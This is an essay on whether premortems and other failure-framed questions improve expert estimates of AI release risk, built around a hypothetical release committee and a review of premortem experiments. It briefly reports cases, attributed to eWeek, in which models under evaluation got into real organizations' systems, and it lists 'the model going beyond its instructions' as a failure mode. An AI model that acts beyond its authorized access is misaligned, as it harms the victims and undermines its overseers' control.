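# Does failure-framed elicitation improve estimates of AI deployment risk?

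## What failure-framed questions are and what would count as improvement

A failure-framed question asks an expert to assume or explain a failure, not only to estimate how likely it is. Project managers and safety engineers use such questions to find problems that people overlook or would rather not mention. The best-known form is the premortem, in which team members assume that their plan has failed and each writes down the reasons. Klein (2007) described it to managers in *Performing a Project Premortem*, contrasting it with an ordinary critique, in which a team asks what might go wrong rather than what did.

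Developers of advanced AI regularly have to decide whether to release a new model that might do serious harm, which requires someone to estimate, in numbers or words, how likely that harm is. Failure-framed questions seem like a natural aid, but it is harder to say whether they improve these estimates, partly because "improve" can mean several things.

In an invented example, a company has built a model that writes software and runs commands on its customers' computers. Its release committee estimates a 2% chance that, within 12 months of release, the model will take part in a computer intrusion that costs the victims at least $10 million. The committee then runs a premortem and raises its estimate to 6%, based only on that discussion and without any new test results.

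Real arrangements are not far from this. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a release, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. (OpenAI has overhauled its safety controls since, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, from August 2026.)

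### Why a release decision needs expert probabilities

The committee's 2% is an estimate of deployment risk, the probability that releasing an AI system leads to a specified harm within a specified time. It means that about two out of 100 releases in the same position would lead to the incident within the year. Safety engineers usually include severity in "risk" as well. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses an international standard's definition of risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Here the harm is fixed in advance at $10 million and the period at 12 months, so only the probability is left to debate.

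The committee could estimate the probability by counting past incidents. Suppose it finds 40 earlier releases of roughly comparable models, none of which led to an incident of this kind. Medical researchers use the rule of three in this situation, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives for drug trials with more than 30 participants. If *n* people took the drug and nobody suffered the side effect, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/*n*. For 40 releases that is 7.5%, so the record is consistent with a probability of either 2% or 6%. The upper end would fall to 6% only after 50 releases without an incident, and to 2% only after 150.

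The rule also gives a ceiling rather than an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can make a side effect nobody has observed look more frequent than it is. Whether any failures are observed also depends on how hard investigators looked. If they never traced an intrusion back to the model, that release is counted as clean.

Another problem is that the 40 releases were of other models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does not base its numbers on incident reports, because there are too few of them and the existing ones do not necessarily reveal how a new model will behave. Some incidents are now on record, including cases mentioned by eWeek at Anthropic and Meta in which models under evaluation got into the systems of real organizations. A handful of cases shows that such incidents happen, but a committee needs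 to know how often they will happen with a model that the public has not used yet.

The worst harms are too rare for their risk to be estimated by counting how often they happen. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports a median forecast from four AI models of a 0.01% chance that AI causes a catastrophe within 12 months, where a catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity. By the rule of three, it would take 30,000 years without such a catastrophe to lower the 95% upper bound on its annual probability to 0.01%.

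Other dangerous industries also have few disasters to learn from, so they estimate the risk of one from the smaller failures that could cause it. Nuclear engineers break a meltdown into pump failures, valve failures and operator errors, give each a probability, and combine them. This works when engineers can identify the failures in advance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that they cannot do this for general-purpose AI systems in open-ended settings. The paper notes that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both call for developers to assess the risks from such systems but largely leave the method open. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them.

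That leaves expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts when data are too sparse to supply them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) names several established methods, all of which aim to produce a single probability distribution that represents current expert opinion. In one of them, the IDEA protocol, experts first estimate alone, then discuss their answers and revise them, and an organizer combines the revised figures. Suppose three experts start at 1%, 2% and 9%, and the discussion shows that the third had counted incidents below the $10 million threshold. The third expert revises to 3%, the other two keep their estimates, and the average is 2%.

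*Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on using language models as panelists, points out that full expert panels are too expensive for small organizations and too slow for fast-moving fields. A release committee with a launch date will often settle for something rougher, such as a one-hour meeting, and the wording of the question can then matter more.

### How to judge a probability

People who recommend premortems often present them as a cure for overconfidence. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) found that researchers use that word for three different faults. A student who thinks she got five quiz questions right when she got three has overestimated her performance. One who thinks she came top of the class when half the class beat her has overestimated her rank. The third fault is excessive precision. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer,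 it does so less than half the time.

Misjudging its rank matters little for a release committee, but the other two faults matter more. A committee that gives each of 100 releases a 98% chance of a year without an incident expects two incidents. If five occur, it has overestimated its chances of success. If it also said it was 90% sure that the number of incidents would be between one and three, it was too precise as well.

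A low risk estimate is overconfident only if the harm happens more often than the estimate implies. Nobody should assume that low estimates for rare harms are overconfident, because Moore and Healy also cite studies in which people overestimated small risks, such as the risk of injury in a terrorist attack.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a committee gives 10% to each of 50 releases and five of them lead to an incident, its 10% forecasts are well calibrated. The same test works for ranges. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, experts gave ranges that they expected to contain the outcome 75% of the time, but on average fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside those ranges.

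Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. If one of ten releases goes wrong, a forecaster who gave each a 10% chance of failure is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose which release to delay. A forecaster who gave 50% to two releases, including the bad one, and 0% to the other eight is just as well calibrated and also narrows the search to two. A premortem that only tripled every probability a committee gave would not change the committee's discrimination.

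The Brier score measures both qualities together. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The forecaster who said 10% ten times scores (0.9² + 9 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.09, and the other forecaster scores (0.5² + 0.5²) / 10 = 0.05.

The score means little without many forecasts. *Scalable Delphi* points out that forecasts are testable because the outcome eventually arrives and can in principle be compared with the prediction. But a single year's outcome gives the committee only weak evidence about which of two forecasts was sounder. If the year is quiet, a forecast of 2% scores 0.0004 and one of 6% scores 0.0036, so the lower forecast scores better. If the incident happens, they score about 0.96 and 0.88, so the higher forecast scores better. This holds whichever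 forecast was sounder, and a quiet year is by far the most likely result under both.

This arithmetic requires numbers, but companies often publish their risk estimates in words. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the overall risk of sabotage by its own models at "very low but not negligible". From this and similar ratings, it concluded that the company's development and deployment to date passed a cost-benefit test for society. By August, the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). That change may well be in the right direction, but nobody can score it, and a committee whose estimate moved from 2% to 6% might use the same word for both.

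### Four questions that share a name

The term "failure-framed" covers at least four different requests. Here is each one as the committee might hear it, where "the incident" means the $10 million intrusion.

| What the question does | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Assumes the failure and asks for an explanation (the premortem) | "It is twelve months from now. We released the model and the incident happened. Write down every reason you can think of." |
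| Asks for the chance of failure instead of success | "How likely is it that the release leads to the incident within 12 months?" in place of "How likely is it that we get through 12 months without the incident?" |
| Lists failure modes one by one | "Give the chance that each of these leads to the incident within 12 months: a stolen customer account; a user who talks the model out of its refusals; the model going beyond its instructions; anything else." |
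| Asks experts how their own estimate could prove wrong | "You said 2%. A year from now it is plain that this figure was badly off. What did you miss, and was it too low or too high?" |

Only the premortem asks people to assume the incident has happened. Imagining an intrusion gives nobody a reason to expect one, so if the committee wants a probability, it has to drop the assumption and return to the original question. Many premortem users skip that step because they want the reasons for the failure rather than a probability. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first one may occur.

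Asking about failure instead of success is a much smaller change. The two probabilities must add up to 100%, so an expert who gives the release a 98% chance of a year without the incident has implied a 2% chance of the incident. If the same expert answers 6% when the question mentions the incident, the extra four points came from the wording.

Listing failure modes is standard engineering practice. Touzet and colleagues describe two forms of it and apply both to AI. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers go through a system part by part and ask how each part could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start with the bad event and work back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. People doing a premortem also reason backward from a failure, but engineers drawing a fault tree do not have to pretend that the failure has happened, and they can attach a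 probability to each branch.

The last wording is about errors in the estimate rather than failure of the release, and it is the only one of the four that explicitly allows the expert to lower the estimate as well as raise it. The IDEA protocol includes a similar step. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* applies the protocol by having each expert give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. This makes experts think about error in both directions, though it does not by itself make them say where the error would come from. In a small test described in the same paper, researchers sent a cybersecurity specialist twelve probabilities to review, having falsified three of them along with the reasoning, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, and the errors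 he caught were not his own.

A committee can use all four questions in one afternoon. If its risk estimate then rises from 2% to 6%, nobody will know which question caused the change. Evidence about one question also doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

### Three meanings of "improvement"

The committee could say that the premortem improved its work because it found more risks and more important ones. Suppose the committee had listed four routes to the incident beforehand and eleven afterwards, and one of the new ones is serious: customers can switch off the logs that the company's monitoring relies on. This is useful to know even without a probability, because the company can close the gap. Klein recommends the method for this kind of reason. He writes that it helps people spot problems early and voice doubts they had kept to themselves, but he does not claim that it produces accurate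 probabilities.

A longer list of failure routes does not determine what the risk estimate should be. The seven new routes might add five percentage points in total, or only 0.05. If the original 2% already included an allowance for things the committee had not thought of, some of the new routes were already covered by it, and the total should hardly change. If the company then closes the logging gap, the real risk falls, and the 6% applies only to the product as it was before the fix.

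The committee could also mean that its number is less overconfident. Suppose releases like this one lead to the incident 3% of the time, though nobody in the room can know that. The committee's original estimate of 2% was then too low. The premortem raised it to 6%, which removed the overconfidence but left the estimate three percentage points from the true rate instead of one. Similarly, if the committee widens its range from "1% to 3%" to "1% to 15%", the range is more likely to contain the true rate, but the committee's best guess may be no closer than before.

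Or the committee could mean that the number is more accurate, which is what matters when a decision depends on the number. If the real frequency is *p* and the committee always says *q*, its average Brier score over many releases is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Only the second term depends on what the committee says, so the better estimate is the one nearer to *p*. For example, 6% is a better estimate than 2% only if *p* is above 4%.

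| Incidents per 100 releases | Brier score for 2% | Brier score for 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0124 |
| 3 | 0.0292 | 0.0300 |
| 4 | 0.0388 | 0.0388 |
| 5 | 0.0484 | 0.0476 |
| 8 | 0.0772 | 0.0740 |

In the row for three incidents, the committee may have found all seven new risks and lost all of its overconfidence, but its score is still worse than if it had stayed at 2%. In the row for five incidents, the same premortem, with the same list and discussion, made the estimate more accurate. The two cases differ only in the number of incidents, which the premortem did not measure.

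The gaps in the table are also too small to detect easily in practice. If the real frequency were 2%, there would be about a 45% chance of no incidents in 40 releases. At 6%, the chance would be about 8%. The company's own history is therefore unlikely to show whether the real frequency is above or below 4%. Nobody appears to have run a direct trial of failure-framed questions on experts judging AI releases. If a 6% estimate ends up in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, the length of the list behind it doesn't show whether it is more accurate than the 2% estimate.

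## What premortem experiments have found

*Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) reports that a Google search for premortems in March 2018 returned 278,000 results, but it describes only five studies of the technique since Klein published his article in 2007. A few more have appeared since. Most of the studies measure how many problems people think of, or how confident they feel about a plan afterwards. They therefore provide evidence on whether premortems turn up risks and lower confidence, but very little on whether they make probability estimates more accurate.

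### The procedure

Klein starts a premortem once the team has heard the plan. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run facilities for the US Department of Energy, gives more detailed instructions in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), which draws on almost eight years of premortems at Savannah River, a US nuclear site. In these instructions, the briefing covers the first period of operation as well as construction, so that the team also looks for faults that would cripple the finished plant. For an AI release, the briefing would cover what customers will do with the model as well as how the company will ship it.

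The leader then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. EFCOG's facilitators describe the failure in dramatic detail, telling participants that the project ran far over budget, lawsuits have been filed, people have lost their jobs, and former teammates avoid each other's eyes in the street. The announcement is meant to make criticism safe, because pointing out flaws is now the task the leader has set rather than a way of doubting a colleague's work.

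Without the announcement, people often keep their doubts to themselves. McDermott (2023) describes how Klein demonstrated this in a 2022 class. Klein gave the audience time to read the workshop's agenda, then asked for questions or comments, but nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events but had explained them away.

Next, everyone spends a few minutes independently writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. Klein particularly wants the reasons that people would normally leave out as impolitic. For example, an executive at one very large company suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest waned when the CEO retired. EFCOG forbids talking during this step, which can last 20 minutes, because in ordinary brainstorming the most vocal people set the direction and the others follow.

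The team members then take turns reading out one reason at a time, beginning with the project manager, until the leader has recorded them all. Klein does not explain why the manager goes first, but a manager who names a flaw in the plan presumably makes it easier for everyone else to do the same. EFCOG explains that people read only one reason per turn because a first speaker who read out a whole list might cover everything the next person had written.

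The last step is to change the plan. Klein leaves this to the project manager, who goes through the list after the session. EFCOG has the whole team write a response under each risk, and suggests giving each person three sticky notes to mark the risks that worry them most. In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for military air-campaign planners. A man who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting said in the premortem that one algorithm would take hours on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team adopted it and the project succeeded.

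None of these steps involves estimating a probability. Klein's web page, *Premortem Method of Risk Assessment*, says the goal is to raise the success rate of plans. Others have adapted the method to estimates. *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022) offers guidance written partly with geologists' estimates in mind. Experts first give a judgment, then imagine that it proved incorrect or that the plan failed, and write down reasons separately before sharing them. The guidance suggests that this may help them estimate the true risk more accurately. For support, it cites a 2009 article by Daniel Kahneman and Klein, which discusses when to trust experts' intuition and does not report an experiment on premortems.

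### Where the 30% figure comes from

Klein's article cites one piece of research, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), who studied prospective hindsight: imagining that a future event has already happened and explaining it as if looking back. A leader who says "the project has failed" instead of "the project might fail" changes two things at once. The failure moves from the future into the past, and it also becomes certain. Mitchell and her colleagues separated the two. If they had been studying the release committee from the earlier example, with its $10 million computer intrusion, the questions might have looked like this (the wordings are invented):

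| | Set in the future | Set in the past |
|---|---|---|
| **Certain** | "The incident will happen next year. Why?" | "The incident happened last year. Why?" |
| **Uncertain** | "The incident may happen next year. Why might it?" | "The incident may have happened last year. Why might it have?" |

Whether an event was described as certain affected people's explanations more than the tense used to describe it. When the researchers described an event as certain, people gave longer explanations that relied more on specific episodes. In the committee's case, an episode might be "a contractor at one customer reused a password, and a thief used the account to run commands over a holiday weekend", while a vaguer explanation would be "some customers have poor security".

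Imagining the failure from a point in the future may therefore add little. A leader who said "this release is going to cause the incident, so tell me how" might get much of the same effect, because the effect comes from treating the incident as certain. This is slightly uncomfortable, since the certainty is the one part of the exercise that everyone knows to be false.

*The premortem*, a chapter on Jason Collins's website, reports that people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess whether the reasons were any good. The additional reasons could be important, far-fetched, or repeats of the others in different words.

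Klein's article instead says that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". A reason can only be correct if the outcome has happened and someone has worked out what caused it. The chapter on Collins's site points out the difference between the two statements, but by then many people had copied Klein's. EFCOG told its members that studies had shown an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes the 30% as a gain in the ability to identify reasons for future outcomes, and cites both Mitchell and Klein.

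*Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a health paper, overstates the 1989 result. It credits the study with showing that prospective hindsight "enhanced the accuracy of identifying future outcomes by 30%", but the experiment counted reasons and did not measure forecast accuracy. A release committee that raised its estimate from 2% to 6% after a premortem could reasonably conclude from this paper that the premortem had made its estimate more accurate.

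### Whether premortems find more risks

A 2016 study by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, which was also the subject of Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, provided better evidence on the quality of reasons. A "black swan" here is a hard-to-predict event that could be catastrophic. The researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced program managers and engineers from government and the defense industry to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either the premortem or brainstorming. Every team then had 45 minutes to find risks in the same plan and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse.

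Senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. They scored each risk for creativity and plausibility, and counted it as a "quality" risk if both scores were above 70. The premortem teams produced significantly more quality risks and recommended better changes to the plan.

The scenario came from a real project that had run into serious problems its planners missed, so the panel could check which teams had named those problems. The premortem teams did better at this too. No other premortem experiment comes as close to testing whether people "correctly identify" reasons. This experiment would be a better source for Klein's sentence than Mitchell, but it appeared nine years too late and doesn't yield a figure of 30%.

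However, the researchers used a project that had gone wrong, so a team that raised more alarms had more chances to hit a real problem. The test doesn't show how many serious-sounding risks the same team would have found in a project that went smoothly. A false alarm wastes a little time for someone revising a plan, but it matters more for someone estimating a probability, because a method that makes every project look troubled will raise the estimates for safe releases as well as dangerous ones.

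The scoring also favored creative risks. A stolen password is a highly plausible route to the committee's $10 million intrusion, but it might not count as a quality risk because it isn't creative. Yet ordinary, likely causes can make up most of the probability of a failure. Novel causes are worth finding even when they add little to that probability, because nobody has dealt with them yet.

The sample is also effectively smaller than 101 people, because teammates influence each other. The number of teams matters more than the number of people, and 101 people in teams of four to six make between 17 and 25 teams.

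In *Impact of the Type of Audit Team Discussions*, Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009) had 111 auditors from a "Big Four" accounting firm look for possible frauds. According to Dickinson, the premortem beat brainstorming on both the number and the quality of the risks the auditors identified. Auditors resemble a release committee in one respect, since part of their job is to look for trouble that others may have hidden.

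Brainstorming is a fairly weak comparison, though. In a typical brainstorming session, people call out ideas as they think of them, while in a premortem they first write alone. *Premortem*, a 2020 conference poster by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, cites an earlier meta-analysis which found that groups brainstorming together produce fewer unique ideas than the same number of people brainstorming separately. Some of the premortem's advantage may therefore come from the ten minutes of writing alone, which a committee could do without imagining a failure.

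Peabody (2017) compared the premortem with a tougher alternative, the worst-case scenario method, which also directs attention to what could go wrong. In one experiment, 72 people used one of the two methods to evaluate their own group's plan for an engineering task. The methods produced similar numbers of reasons for failure and of solutions, with no statistically significant difference. In another, 82 people evaluated a complex plan that was new to them, and those using the premortem came up with more reasons. In both experiments, the two methods led people to different kinds of reasons. A group would probably learn more by using both methods than by running a longer premortem.

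#### Records from working teams

The largest collection of premortems outside the laboratory is EFCOG's, from Savannah River. In 39 sessions of about three hours each, teams identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session, with a range of 11 to 60. Teams at the site usually follow a premortem with a more systematic review, in which they look for further risks in each project activity, such as design, permits, construction and testing. Of the 425 risks that ended up on the projects' official registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems.

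The premortem may have produced most of the risks in the register because the teams did it first. They could list the obvious risks then, and the later review was credited only with those that remained. If the review had come first, it might have produced most of the register instead. EFCOG had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the order mattered. The risks from the two sources were about equally severe. In the premortem lists, 19% fell into the two most serious categories, and EFCOG judged the proportions in the later reviews to be essentially the same.

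Experienced teams missed the remaining 112 risks, about a quarter of those they later thought worth registering, even though they had just spent three hours imagining disaster. Some of the missed risks were serious. EFCOG acknowledges that an early premortem will never catch everything. Any probability that a committee builds from its premortem list therefore needs an allowance for causes not on the list.

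*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, 68 people in all, through a year-long game development project. Each team rated its design plan, ran a premortem early on and then revised the plan. The teams listed an average of 17.8 unique reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent or soften them. The study had no comparison group, so it's hard to say whether 17.8 is a lot.

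Many of the reasons the teams gave concerned the game's complexity, such as too many levels or branching paths, and most teams wrote down solutions. But few revised their plans to make the game simpler, which surprised the researchers. A company might do the same. Its committee could list "the model can run commands without anyone approving them," agree that this is the most dangerous feature, and release the model with it anyway because customers want it. The list would then be strong evidence that the committee had looked for risks, but not that it had reduced them.

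Bettin, Steelman and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*, describe a premortem they ran in their own design team. They imagined failures across the whole range of the system's use, then worked out how to eliminate, reduce or monitor each risk. They found the exercise valuable, both for the unexpected risks it brought up and for the team's communication, but they were judging their own meeting.

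### What happens to confidence

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, ran the best-known experiment on whether premortems make people less confident in a plan. They gave 178 university students a plan for responding to an H1N1 flu outbreak and assigned them to one of five conditions: a premortem, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only, an open critique, or a control. The premortem lowered confidence the most, by about twice as much as listing pros and cons or cons alone.

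The comparison with listing cons is the most informative because those students also focused on what was wrong with the plan but were not told that it had already failed. Veinott and colleagues attribute the premortem's larger effect to combining a focus on failure with certainty that the failure has happened, which fits what Mitchell and her colleagues found about explanations.

The students reported less confidence in the plan, which people often describe, as Dickinson does, as a reduction in overconfidence. But they were rating a plan on paper, with no record of how often such plans succeed, so the drop could have made them either more or less realistic.

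After rating the plan a second time, the students thought of solutions to the problems they had found, and their confidence went back up, by more in the premortem condition than in any other. The effect of a premortem on an estimate therefore depends heavily on when the estimate is made. The release committee might put the risk at 2% before the exercise, 6% after listing possible failures, and 3% half an hour later, once it has written a fix for each one.

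Whether the rise is justified depends on whether the solutions are carried out. Writing down "improve logging" makes the product safer only if someone then closes the logging gap. A committee that records only one figure should at least note which fixes it assumes somebody will make.

Keysor and colleagues tested the drop in confidence again with a different plan. They asked students to imagine an email from their university's IT department about a possible security breach. The email gave them five days to change their passwords or lose network access. The 53 students in the first experiment rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that this plan would succeed. One group then did a premortem, another imagined that the plan had completely succeeded and explained why (a "promortem"), and a control group did an unrelated task. All three then rated the plan again.

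Confidence fell more after the premortem than in the other groups, and only the premortem group differed significantly from the control group. Keysor and colleagues report an effect size of 0.81 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call large. But the 53 students were split into three groups of only about 18 each. When comparing two groups of that size, an estimate of 0.81 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.5, so the real effect could be anywhere from slight to very large.

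Having people imagine success as well may not cancel out the effect, because imagining success did not raise confidence significantly above that of the control group. If this held up in larger samples, a committee that spent half an hour on each exercise would end up more pessimistic than it started.

In a second experiment, 43 students did a premortem either alone or in a group, and the researchers found no significant difference in how much their confidence changed. (The poster reports a test statistic of 0.85 and a *p*-value of 0.772, which are inconsistent. A statistic of 0.085 would match the *p*-value, and neither statistic is close to significance.) Keysor and colleagues conclude that working in groups did no harm, but the experiment was too small to support that. With about 21 people in each condition, it would miss a medium-sized difference roughly two times out of three.

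#### When listing risks makes people more optimistic

Thinking about risks does not always lower confidence. In *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism*, Jørgensen reports four experiments from around 2010 with software developers in Ukraine, Vietnam and Poland and software project managers in Norway. He randomly split the participants in each experiment into two groups. One group named only the most important risk, or the three most important, while the other spent considerably more time identifying risks. Immediately afterwards, the developers estimated how much work the project would take, while the managers estimated the chance that a project to organize a conference would succeed.

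All four experiments supported Jørgensen's prediction that more work on risks would make people more optimistic and more confident. Software developers already tend to be too optimistic and too confident. Their projects take on average about 30% more effort than they estimate, and only 60% to 70% of outcomes fall inside the ranges they are 90% sure of.

Jørgensen offers several explanations. People tend to begin with the worst risk and work down, so those who make long lists finish with trivial ones, which are fresh in their minds when they make the estimate. The last few risks are also hard to think of, which people may take as a sign that there isn't much left to worry about. Or they may feel that a risk is under control once they have written it down.

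Jørgensen's participants were not told to assume that the project had failed, so these experiments were not premortems. He also chose simple projects in which a longer search was unlikely to reveal anything important, and he notes that finding an important risk should make estimates more realistic. Still, the participants were professionals making the kind of estimates they make at work, and they moved in the opposite direction from Veinott's students. Assuming certain failure may lower confidence, while listing risks may sometimes raise it. If so, a committee that lists risks without imagining failure could end up more confident than it began. Savannah River premortems produced an average of 32 risks, enough that many of the last ones listed could be trivial.

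#### Blaming the weather

The largest study is Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer's *Problems with Premortems*, which recruited 2,345 participants online across three preregistered studies and a pilot. (Preregistering a study means publishing its plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select convenient results later.) The paper later appeared in the 2022 proceedings of the Academy of Management with the subtitle "Self-Serving Attribution Bias in a Popular Debiasing Strategy".

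Here the participants evaluated their own prospects. In the first study, 937 people predicted NBA playoff results. In the second, 708 made predictions about fantasy football, and in the third, 615 set themselves a health goal. In the pilot, 85 people solved anagrams. The researchers paid participants according to how well they did in all but the health-goal study.

After making a prediction or setting a goal, people did one of four things, of which each study compared three. In the premortem, they imagined a bad result and gave at least two reasons for it. In the "preparade" they did the same for a good result, and in the "preflection" they explained their result without any hint of whether it was good or bad. Others did nothing. Everyone then had a chance to improve their prospects, for example by doing some research or changing the prediction, and said how confident they were. (In the anagram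 pilot, they stated their confidence before this chance.)

The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with the preparade. This study is the best evidence that the effect on confidence is real, because of its sample size and because its team did not include Klein or Veinott.

The imagined result also changed how people explained it. Those who imagined failing were more likely to give causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, while those who imagined succeeding gave more credit to their own skill and effort. The researchers had assigned similar people to the same task, so luck should have mattered about equally whichever result they imagined. The gap between the two groups therefore suggests that people were protecting their self-image. Some outside causes are still good explanations, since an injury to a star player can ruin a basketball prediction.

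In the release committee, the equivalent would be a list that includes a sophisticated attacker, a careless customer and a surprise from a competitor, but not "we cut the security review to make the launch date". Private writing is supposed to bring out reasons like that last one. It protects people from embarrassment in front of their colleagues, but it can't do much about reasons they would rather not admit to themselves. Someone who didn't work on the release might be more willing to write such a reason down. EFCOG recommends inviting a "wild card" participant from outside the project, though for a fresh perspective and not because of this research.

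The bias toward outside causes matters less for estimating the probability of a failure than for deciding what to do about the risk. A $10 million intrusion costs the victims the same whoever is to blame, so a list of outside causes could still support a sensible estimate. But a company can't fix causes outside its control. Gandhi and colleagues found that the premortem lowered people's confidence, and they found no difference between the groups in whether people took action to improve their results.

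### Whether the plans worked better

In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 army cadets in an officer-training program at Michigan Technological University worked in small teams on six field challenges that were new to them. Each team used a shortened premortem for half of the challenges and its normal way of evaluating plans for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, made fewer errors and were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and the course took no longer overall. Peabody's 2017 version of the study, with 52 cadets, also found fewer fouls and less fixation, with no change in the time spent planning or carrying out the plan.

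The study measured real performance, and because it compared each team with itself, differences in skill between teams matter less. Unlike Gandhi's participants, the cadets were about to carry out the plan themselves and could change it on the spot, which might explain the contrast. The release committee is somewhere in between, since it can order a fix but has to wait for engineers to build it.

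The study does not directly test estimates, though, because the researchers did not report whether the cadets became better at predicting their own errors. If a committee's premortem improves the release, as the cadets' premortems improved their plans, and also makes people more pessimistic about it, the true risk falls while the stated risk rises.

### Experts and real outcomes

Three of the controlled comparisons used people with relevant professional experience: Trotman's auditors, Gallop's managers and engineers, and Jørgensen's software professionals. Trotman and Gallop measured the risks that people found, and nobody in Jørgensen's study did a premortem. The evidence that premortems lower confidence comes from students and people recruited online. Experts' confidence could fall less, because they already know how plans usually fail, or more, because they can imagine a failure in convincing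 detail.

Even fewer studies check their results against real outcomes. Gallop's panel compared the teams' risks with what had gone wrong in one historical project, and the cadets' errors were real. In one of Jørgensen's experiments, he knew how much work other developers had needed to build the same software. Gandhi and colleagues could in principle have scored predictions about basketball, football and anagrams, but they present results on confidence, blame and action. None of these studies had experts give probabilities before and after a premortem and then compared both with what happened.

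Much of the evidence also comes from the same researchers. Elizabeth Veinott is an author of the 2010 experiment, the 2020 poster, the study of game developers and the 2022 case study, and she supervised Peabody's thesis. Klein, who invented the method, is also an author of the 2010 experiment. This overlap is normal for a small field, but it makes independent replications more valuable. Nobody appears to have published a controlled one between 2022 and 2026. The studies by Bettin and Roose from those years have no comparison group.

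| Study | Sample | Comparison | Outcome measured | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues (1989) | Not experts in the events | Certain or uncertain event; past or future | Explanations and number of reasons | About 30% more reasons when certain |
| Trotman and colleagues | 111 auditors | Brainstorming | Number and quality of fraud risks | Better |
| Veinott and colleagues | 178 students | Pros and cons; cons; critique; control | Confidence in a flu plan | Down, then up after solutions |
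| Gallop and colleagues | 101 managers and engineers | Brainstorming | Quality of risks; match with a real case | Better |
| *Premortem light*; Peabody | 48 cadets; 52 in the later version | Usual planning method | Errors in field tasks | Fewer |
| Peabody, two further experiments | 72 and 82 people | Worst-case method | Number of reasons | No clear difference; more |
| Keysor and colleagues | 53 students | Imagined success; filler task | Confidence in a password plan | Down |
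| Keysor and colleagues, second experiment | 43 students | Alone or in a group | Confidence in the same plan | No clear difference |
| Gandhi and colleagues | 2,345 people online | Imagined success; neutral imagining; nothing | Confidence; blame; action | Down; more outside causes; no difference |
| Roose and colleagues | 68 game developers in ten teams | None | Reasons, solutions, changes to plans | 17.8 reasons per team; few designs scaled back |
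| Jørgensen (risk lists, not premortems) | Software professionals in four countries | Shorter search for risks | Estimates of effort or success | More optimistic |

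## Why explaining a failure makes it seem more likely

Premortems lower people's confidence in a plan. A likely cause is the explanation effect, which psychologists found three decades before anyone measured this drop in confidence. People who explain or imagine an outcome usually judge it more likely afterwards, even if they know it was made up. This happens with pleasant outcomes as well as unpleasant ones, so low mood alone does not explain the effect.

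### Invented futures

In 1977, Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz had people read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and explain why a particular event, such as a suicide or a contribution to the Peace Corps, might have happened later in a patient's life. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) reports that the readers came to believe the patient was more likely to do what they had explained, even though they knew the event was hypothetical. In 1981, Steven Sherman and colleagues similarly found that people who explained why they might succeed at a future anagram task became more optimistic about succeeding.

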